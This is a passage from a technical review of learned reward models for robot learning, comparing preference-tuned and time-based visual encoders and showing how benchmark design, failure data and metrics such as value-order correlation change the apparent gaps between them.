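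Task information also had limits. When an encoder learned to predict both future images and rewards, policies did better than with image prediction alone but still learned slowly, because predicting images required the encoder to keep the background. Adding rankings to a time-based loss could cause the same problem. Encoders that relied on rewards also sometimes did worse than those that copied actions. If the recorded rewards can be predicted without some relevant detail, learning to predict them doesn't require the encoder to keep it, and adding rankings that never depend on that detail wouldn't help.

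Timing and rankings can also help each other. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) adds a prediction task to a direct preference reward model. One part of the network combines the current state and the robot's action into an embedding, and a simple layer uses it to predict the embedding of the next state. Another layer turns the same embedding into a reward and learns from preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. The prediction task can train on all of the robot's experience, while the preferences cover only a few pairs of clips.

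With 50 preferences on a simulated walking task, the standard method reached 21 percent of the performance achieved with the true reward. Adding prediction raised this to 62 or 66 percent, depending on the version, while the standard method reached 74 percent with 500 preferences. The gains were less consistent in robot manipulation, where one version collapsed. Metcalf and colleagues used simulated judges and mostly gave the network positions and speeds instead of images, so in those experiments the prediction part had no shadows or backgrounds to learn from. Still, a small number of rankings evidently produces better results when the network already represents how the world changes.

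### Comparisons that nobody had to make

*Robometer* tests what comparisons between videos add to training on progress alone. It does not ask people to rank anything. Its training pairs come from three sources:

- a successful attempt and a failed or less complete one at the same task;
- a video of the requested task and a video of another task;
- a normal video and a copy in which part of the action runs backwards.

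All videos have the same number of frames during training. This removes length as a distractor by hand, so the model cannot learn to use it as a sign of quality.

The researchers trained three versions of the model. The first was trained only on progress, using successful demonstrations. The second added comparisons but still no real failures. The full version also included failed attempts. They tested all three in the LIBERO-90 simulation and on 976 real videos from scenes outside the training data. The order score is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the final rewards rank failed, imperfect and successful attempts. The gap is the average final reward of successes minus that of failures.

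| Training | Simulation: order | Simulation: gap | New scenes: order | New scenes: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If no two attempts tie, an order score of 0.31 means about 66 percent of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82 percent. Comparisons brought most of the gain in the new scenes, but failed attempts brought more than comparisons did in the simulation. The longer version of *Robometer* reports that the full model's gains held in all the data sets from new scenes.

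The correlation between reward and frame order barely changed in the new scenes, at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94. A model's reward can track elapsed time almost perfectly in a successful video and still be poor at distinguishing success from failure. Training on comparisons enabled the model to make that distinction without human rankings, though someone still had to record which attempts had failed. These results don't measure how much the reward changes with the lighting or the camera.

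In a different set-up, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, found that comparing whole videos did not help. They continued training one progress model in several ways and used the resulting models to provide extra reward for robots learning four simulated tasks. With progress labels alone, the success rate averaged 19.6 percent over the course of training. Adding comparisons between whole videos gave 19.4 percent, and adding comparisons between moments within a video gave 36.7 percent.

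These comparisons use events that people and a language model mark in the videos. If a cup slips from the gripper, the moments after the drop should score lower than the moment before it, and also lower than the moment when the robot has picked the cup up again. Let p be the predicted progress after the drop, q the lower of the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and m a margin. The loss is

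L = max(0, p − q + m)²

If q is 0.6, p is 0.7 and m is 0.1, the loss is 0.04. With the same q and m, it is zero when p is 0.5 or less. A ranking of whole videos would mark the attempt with the drop as worse but would not show when it went wrong, which matters because a robot's reward depends on changes from one moment to the next.

To check whether the extra videos explained the gain, Nie and colleagues repeated the training with the same mixture of videos but without the new loss. The average fell back to 19.1 percent. When they instead removed the progress labels, predictions varied by only 0.002 within a video, too little to guide a robot. The study does not contradict RAPL, because it has no optimal-transport reward and concerns progress rather than personal preferences. But it does show that the value of human judgments can depend greatly on what people are asked to compare.

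### The shortage of bad attempts

Both studies used failures that most robot datasets leave out. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), who had all worked on RAPL, argue in *Position* that this omission makes reward models give rewards that are too high. They tested three recent reward models on real robot videos that human evaluators had scored from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, GVL (which uses GPT-5 to judge the frames) and Robo-Dopamine (a fine-tuned vision-language model). They counted how often each model ranked two attempts at a task in the same order as the evaluator. Guessing would be right half the time.

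| Kind of task | Agreement with the evaluators (%) |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72 to 77 |
| Turning objects or pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52 to 62 |

In one video, two robot hands lift a lid and knock it into a bowl, although the instruction was to avoid the bowl. All three models keep giving high rewards because the lid is approaching the table. In another, the robot pours nuts onto a plate and spills some beside it, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. In both videos, the models fail to penalise relevant behaviour rather than respond to distractors. Training mainly on successes can cause this failure because a model that never sees a spill can do well by recognising pouring.

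Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested whether examples of failure help GVL by adding them to its prompt, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10 percent, but only when the prompt also included an example of how the reward should change during a failure. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the improvement may be smaller on a new task.

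One objection is that large vision-language models have already seen plenty of accidents on the web. According to the paper, such footage rarely shows a robot and lacks a person's judgment of how bad the behaviour was. Another objection is that collecting failures is slow and sometimes dangerous, so models should report their uncertainty instead. But without examples of failure, it is hard to check how often a model misclassifies a failure as a success.

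RAPL did not face this shortage in simulation, where Tian and colleagues chose videos spread evenly from bad to good. R3M and VIP learned from videos of people doing everyday activities, and TCC learned from demonstrations. Part of RAPL's lead may therefore come from having seen bad attempts. But the effect of the bad attempts is hard to separate from the effect of the rankings, because a bad video teaches an encoder little about quality unless something marks it as bad, and a ranking needs worse videos to put at the bottom. On the real robot, Tian and colleagues got bad attempts from the untuned policy, which often squeezed the bag of chips in the middle, for example. Many robot datasets would have filtered out such attempts.

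## Which benchmarks make the gap look larger or smaller

The lead of a preference-tuned encoder depends on the benchmark as well as on the encoders. RAPL, which is tuned on preference rankings, beat R3M by a wide margin in a simulated tabletop task, but TCC, which like R3M learns without rankings, matched RAPL in a simpler environment. A benchmark's designers choose what counts as success, what the goal looks like, which distractors appear and which metric to report. Each choice can favour encoders trained on rankings or encoders trained on the timing of frames.

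### What the person wants

Tian and colleagues took the grouping task in X-Magical, a two-dimensional toy world, from earlier work on TCC rewards, where the agent only had to deliver the two objects. They added the condition that the objects travel together, and with that condition RAPL's reward clearly beat TCC's.

Another comparison dropped the condition and used 150 rankings for RAPL and 500 demonstrations for TCC. The final success rates were comparable, but training was more stable with RAPL's reward.

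Much of TCC's recovery may come from how success is scored. TCC's reward never uses the person's preferences, so removing one doesn't directly change what the reward encourages. Suppose an agent trained with TCC delivers both objects in nine of ten attempts, but moves them one at a time in six of those nine. The same behaviour has a success rate of 30 percent if the person wants the objects moved together and 90 percent otherwise.

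Tian and colleagues changed what the person wanted but left the images alone. The gap that closed therefore came from a failure to capture that preference, and the experiment doesn't measure distractor sensitivity. The version with the preference is the right test for a user who cares about grouping. The progress-only version is a better starting point for studying distractors because both rewards start out performing equally well. If a distractor were then added, which Tian and colleagues did not do, it would be the likely cause of any new gap. TCC had also trained on the task itself, so its recovery doesn't show how R3M or VIP would perform off the shelf.

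### Where the goal comes from

VIP's goal images in FrankaKitchen came from demonstrations in the same kitchen, and each of the three cameras had its own goal image. In the easier version of each task, Ma and colleagues also started the robot from the 20th frame of the demonstration that supplied the goal. The start and goal images therefore show the same kitchen from the same angle and differ little apart from the arm and the object. In the earlier lamp example, the lamp's gap would be zero throughout. Such a test does not penalize an encoder for recording every lamp and tile, so VIP's success rate of about 30 percent is weak evidence about its sensitivity to distractors. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested VIP only with goals from the same domain.

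On the real robot, the goal embedding was the average over the last frames of all the demonstrations. Averaging can also hide a distractor's effect. Suppose completing the task moves the embedding by 3, switching the lamp moves it by 4 at right angles, and the lamp was on in half of those frames. The averaged goal then lies midway between "on" and "off", 2 from each. Completing the task shortens the distance to the goal from √13 to 2, a reward of 1.6 in either light. With a single goal photograph taken with the lamp off, the reward is 3 with the lamp off and 1 with it on. Averaging makes the reward the same in both lighting conditions, but lower than the single photograph gives when the lamp is off.

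A goal photograph from another kitchen would add to the gap through every difference in walls, worktops and light that the encoder records. VIP may record more of these differences than expected from its main loss, which compares frames within one video. In training, Ma and colleagues also added three pairs of frames from other videos for each clip. If both frames of such a pair lie at distance D from the clip's goal, the exponent in the loss is 1 − 0.02D, so the loss falls as the pair moves away. Training therefore slightly favours recording which room a frame shows, and a benchmark with same-scene goals can't detect this effect.

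The reference video can also show a different robot from the one being scored. To illustrate their Kuka test, Tian and colleagues matched videos of the Kuka arm to an expert video of the Franka arm. This hardly changed RAPL's lead over R3M, whose reward was already very inaccurate.

A written goal contains no background, unlike a goal image. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), which asks a vision-language model how complete a task is in each frame, and compares it with LIV on 20 videos from each of 50 robot datasets. The goal was the written instruction where a dataset had one, and otherwise the last frame of the same video. LIV's scores were close to random when the goal was a sentence, but only slightly worse than GVL's when it was an image.

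As Ma, Hejna and colleagues point out, an embedding that captures only visual similarity can do well with image goals, since frames late in a video tend to resemble its last frame. The choice of goal therefore affects whether LIV looks competitive, as it does with images, or useless, as it does with sentences. The comparison is not clean, because the sentences and the images came with different datasets. LIV's trouble with sentences may also come from language rather than distractors.

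### How the distractors behave

A correlation within one video may not reveal the effect of a stationary distractor, because the reward can weaken and still rank the frames in the right order. A moving distractor is more likely to affect the correlation. The cubes in the clutter task presumably stayed still unless the robot or another object pushed them, so the task is a mild test of encoders that record irrelevant objects, at least when the score is a correlation.

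The gap also depends on whether the distractor accompanies success in the test. In the earlier example, the larger box is red in nine out of ten training comparisons. Suppose a preference-tuned encoder has learned to choose by colour, while an untuned one ignores colour and picks the better video 60 percent of the time. If the test has the same proportions as the training data, the tuned encoder is right 90 percent of the time and leads by 30 points. If colour is unrelated to size in the test, it is right half the time and trails by 10 points. If the larger box is red in only one comparison out of ten, it is right 10 percent of the time and trails by 50.

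Hwang and colleagues' swapped-cube test shows a learned colour cue at its most harmful. A robot in someone's home will more often meet colours that vary for reasons unrelated to the task. Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on the same simulated tasks from which they drew their rankings, so if any colour happened to appear more often in better videos, using it would probably have raised RAPL's score.

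The rankings used to tune RAPL for the clutter task presumably also covered videos with the same cubes and colours as the test. RAPL could learn from these videos that colour did not matter, while R3M could not. This is a real advantage of tuning, but the extra gap it creates may not last in a different kitchen. A stricter benchmark would leave one kind of distractor, such as a new lamp, out of the tuning and introduce it only in the test. The Kuka test, in which RAPL's reward became less accurate, comes closest to this.

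### Full marks for a clock

Many papers on robot rewards report the value-order correlation, or VOC, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced along with GVL. It is the Spearman correlation between a model's scores for the frames of an expert video and the order in which the frames occurred. For n frames without ties,

VOC = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by score and its rank by time. Take two videos of five frames each. In one, a robot opens a door completely. In the other, it opens the door halfway and lets it swing back. One reward measures how far the door is open, and the other only reads a clock.

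| Reward and video | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door angle, success | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock, success | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Door angle, failure | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clock, failure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Both rewards get a perfect VOC score on the successful video. On the failed video, the door reward ends at 0.1, while the clock reward still ends at 1. An encoder that responds only to a steadily moving shadow behaves like the clock reward. Measuring VOC on successful videos therefore makes the gap look smaller, because it hides the fault that most worries critics of time-based training.

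Ma, Hejna and colleagues ran into this problem with the vision-language model behind GVL. When the model received the frames in order, its scores rose steadily whatever the video showed, and the correlations looked much the same for successes and failures. The team now shuffles the frames first. Shuffling would not help with a goal-image reward built on R3M or VIP, because the reward scores each image separately and a shadow's position indicates the time regardless of frame order.

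VOC is still somewhat informative. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues used GVL's scores to weight the training data for seven real two-armed tasks, policies got worse on the two tasks where VOC was below 0.2 but on none of the five where it was above 0.4. Comparing models by VOC alone is risky, though. The table below gives two comparisons from *Robometer*. Kendall's tau again measures how well the final rewards rank attempts by quality.

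| Test videos | Model | VOC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes | GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| New scenes | ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboFAC, a set of robot failures and corrections | Robometer without further training | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| RoboFAC | Qwen3-VL, fully fine-tuned on this set | 0.73 | 0.10 |

In both pairs, the model with the higher VOC is worse at telling good attempts from bad ones.

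The camera can affect the size of the gap as much as the metric does. In Roy and colleagues' button-pressing task, the model trained with R3M's loss led the one trained with VIP's image and text losses by 0.15 to 1.03 in VOC, depending on the camera. When the test was instead to pick the better of two moments from random and imperfect attempts, the lead in accuracy was steady across cameras, at 17, 15 and 18 percentage points, and was largest for the camera with the smallest VOC lead.

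Some benchmarks use elapsed time as the correct answer. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) label eleven evenly spaced frames of each video 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and train a version of Qwen3-VL to predict the label. Exact matches rose from 13.1 percent for the original model to 13.9 percent for the trained one, a gain of 0.8 points. When predictions within 0.2 of the label also count as correct, the gain is 8.6 points, from 42.0 to 50.6 percent.

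The only baseline for these progress scores was the original model, which is a weak one. Its average error was 0.378, and training reduced this to 0.302. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven labels, always answering 0.5 gives a lower average error, 0.273, without using the image. That constant answer would be useless as a reward, whereas the trained model did improve policies on new simulated tasks, so error against elapsed time was a poor measure of the model's usefulness as a reward.

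### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when scores are already so low that a further handicap can hardly lower them. On Tian and colleagues' grouping task without clutter, no untuned encoder led to much more than 10 percent success, so adding clutter could lower these encoders' success rates by about 10 points at most. RAPL's success rate fell from about 70 to 65 percent when clutter was added. If an untuned encoder's rate had fallen from 10 to 5 percent, both would have dropped by 5 points, but the untuned encoder would have lost half of its successes and RAPL only a fourteenth.

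With 50 attempts in each scene, chance could easily hide a drop from 10 to 5 percent, because the standard error of the difference is also about 5 points. Weak baselines therefore make the overall gap look large while hiding how much of it distractors cause. A fairer test would start with a task where every reward works reasonably well and then add the distractor.

How low the scores fall also depends on the metric. When Roy and colleagues averaged over cameras on their door-opening task, VOC was between −0.31 and 0.14 for every loss. The triplet loss, which had reached 0.90 on the drawer task, scored only 0.07. Accuracy on pairs of moments in the door-opening task still ranged from 54 to 65 percent.

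Poor footage can make the gap look smaller, because a good encoder and a bad one could both score near zero on it. GVL's average VOC was 0.74 on the robot dataset RT-1 but −0.01 on DROID. Ma, Hejna and colleagues found that many of the low-scoring DROID videos were shot from poor camera angles or with the arm and objects largely hidden.

The length of training can have a similar effect. In X-Magical's avoiding task, agents learned much faster with RAPL's reward than with the person's true reward. A benchmark that stopped early would rank RAPL's reward above the true reward, even though the true reward produced RAPL's rankings. It would also make an encoder whose reward trains agents more slowly look like one whose reward doesn't work.

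### What recent reward benchmarks cover

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built one of the larger reward benchmarks, with 2,831 videos of real robots. Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so they turned some successes into failures, either by replacing the instruction with one the robot did not carry out or by cutting the video short. They also added attempts from RoboArena, which include real failures, and had people check the test set. Twenty-two vision-language models then rated each attempt from 1 to 5.

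Neither method changes a distractor. When only the instruction differs, the lighting and background are identical in both versions, so sensitivity to them is unlikely to affect which one scores higher. An encoder that takes only images, such as VIP, would give both versions the same score against the same goal image. The shortened videos expose a model that gives every attempt the highest score, but a reward based only on video length would also correctly rate them lower.

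In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that reward models with smaller errors on held-out videos produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks. They had fine-tuned the models on those same tasks, so the result may not hold when the scene changes. Their own two models ranked first and fourth on the benchmark. *Robometer* reports that the smaller of the two, when used to train a real robot, often gave the maximum reward for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object.

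Liang and colleagues compare twelve earlier benchmarks with their own, RRM-Bench-1K. Seven contain at least some failures that arose during recorded attempts or whose origin is undocumented. The other five contain no natural failures. They include PRIMO Bench, which comes closest to testing distractors because it is meant to test progress estimates when the task or scene shifts. Liang and colleagues do not compare whether the benchmarks change the lighting or background while holding the robot's behaviour fixed.

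RRM-Bench-1K consists of 1,117 videos of learned policies, including their natural failures, retries and dropped objects. For each second in which progress changed, a model must classify the change as a rise or a fall. The published figures imply that about 90 percent of these changes are rises, so always answering "rising" would be about 90 percent accurate. The most accurate model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 86.5 percent.

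To avoid rewarding a model that always answers "rising", Liang and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Averaged over rises and falls, always answering "rising" scores about 0.47 and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 0.63, so here too the change of metric reverses the ranking.

The benchmark also includes pairs of videos of the same attempt, one with a clear view and one that hides something important. Nearly every model did worse with the poorer view, but this is only partly a test of distractors because the poorer view also removes needed information. More relevant evidence comes from models that take several camera images and treat one as the main view. Changing the main view altered their answers more often than running the same input twice did, so these models are sensitive to camera position to some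 degree.

The 27 models in this study do not include TCN, R3M, VIP or LIV. Lee and colleagues tested only vision-language models, and the main comparisons in *Robometer* also leave out all four encoders. Li and colleagues held the attempt fixed while changing the camera or the light, but their main test used expert attempts and included none of the four encoders. Recent benchmarks thus tend to offer either failed attempts or controlled changes of scene. A test of these encoders needs both, because a reward that never changes would pass a test of scene changes alone but be useless.

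In the table, the gap is the lead of a preference-tuned encoder over one trained on the timing of frames.

| Benchmark or choice | What it varies | Likely effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Magical with the grouping preference | What the person wants | Larger | TCC's reward ignores how the objects travel |
| X-Magical with progress only | What the person wants | Smaller | Both rewards capture all that counts |
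| Goal image from the same scene, as in FrankaKitchen | Mainly the arm and the object | Smaller | Background differences cancel |
| Goal image from another scene | The background | Larger, if tuning has removed the background | Every recorded difference adds to the distance |
| Goal given as a sentence | The form of the goal | Unclear | No background to match, but language errors enter |
| Clutter that stays still, scored by correlation | Irrelevant objects | Smaller | A constant gap can leave the frames in order |
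| False cue the same in tuning and test | How the cue relates to success | Larger | The test rewards reliance on the cue |
| False cue reversed in the test | How the cue relates to success | Smaller or negative | Reliance on the cue now gives wrong answers |
| Distractor already present in the tuning videos | The tuned encoder's preparation | Larger | Only the tuned encoder could learn to ignore it |
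| VOC on successful videos | Mainly elapsed time | Smaller | A clock gets full marks |
| Failed attempts added | The outcome | Larger, if the untuned reward follows time | A clock rates failures as highly as successes |
| Baselines near zero before the distractor appears | The distractor | Large overall, with the distractor's share hidden | The baselines have little left to lose |
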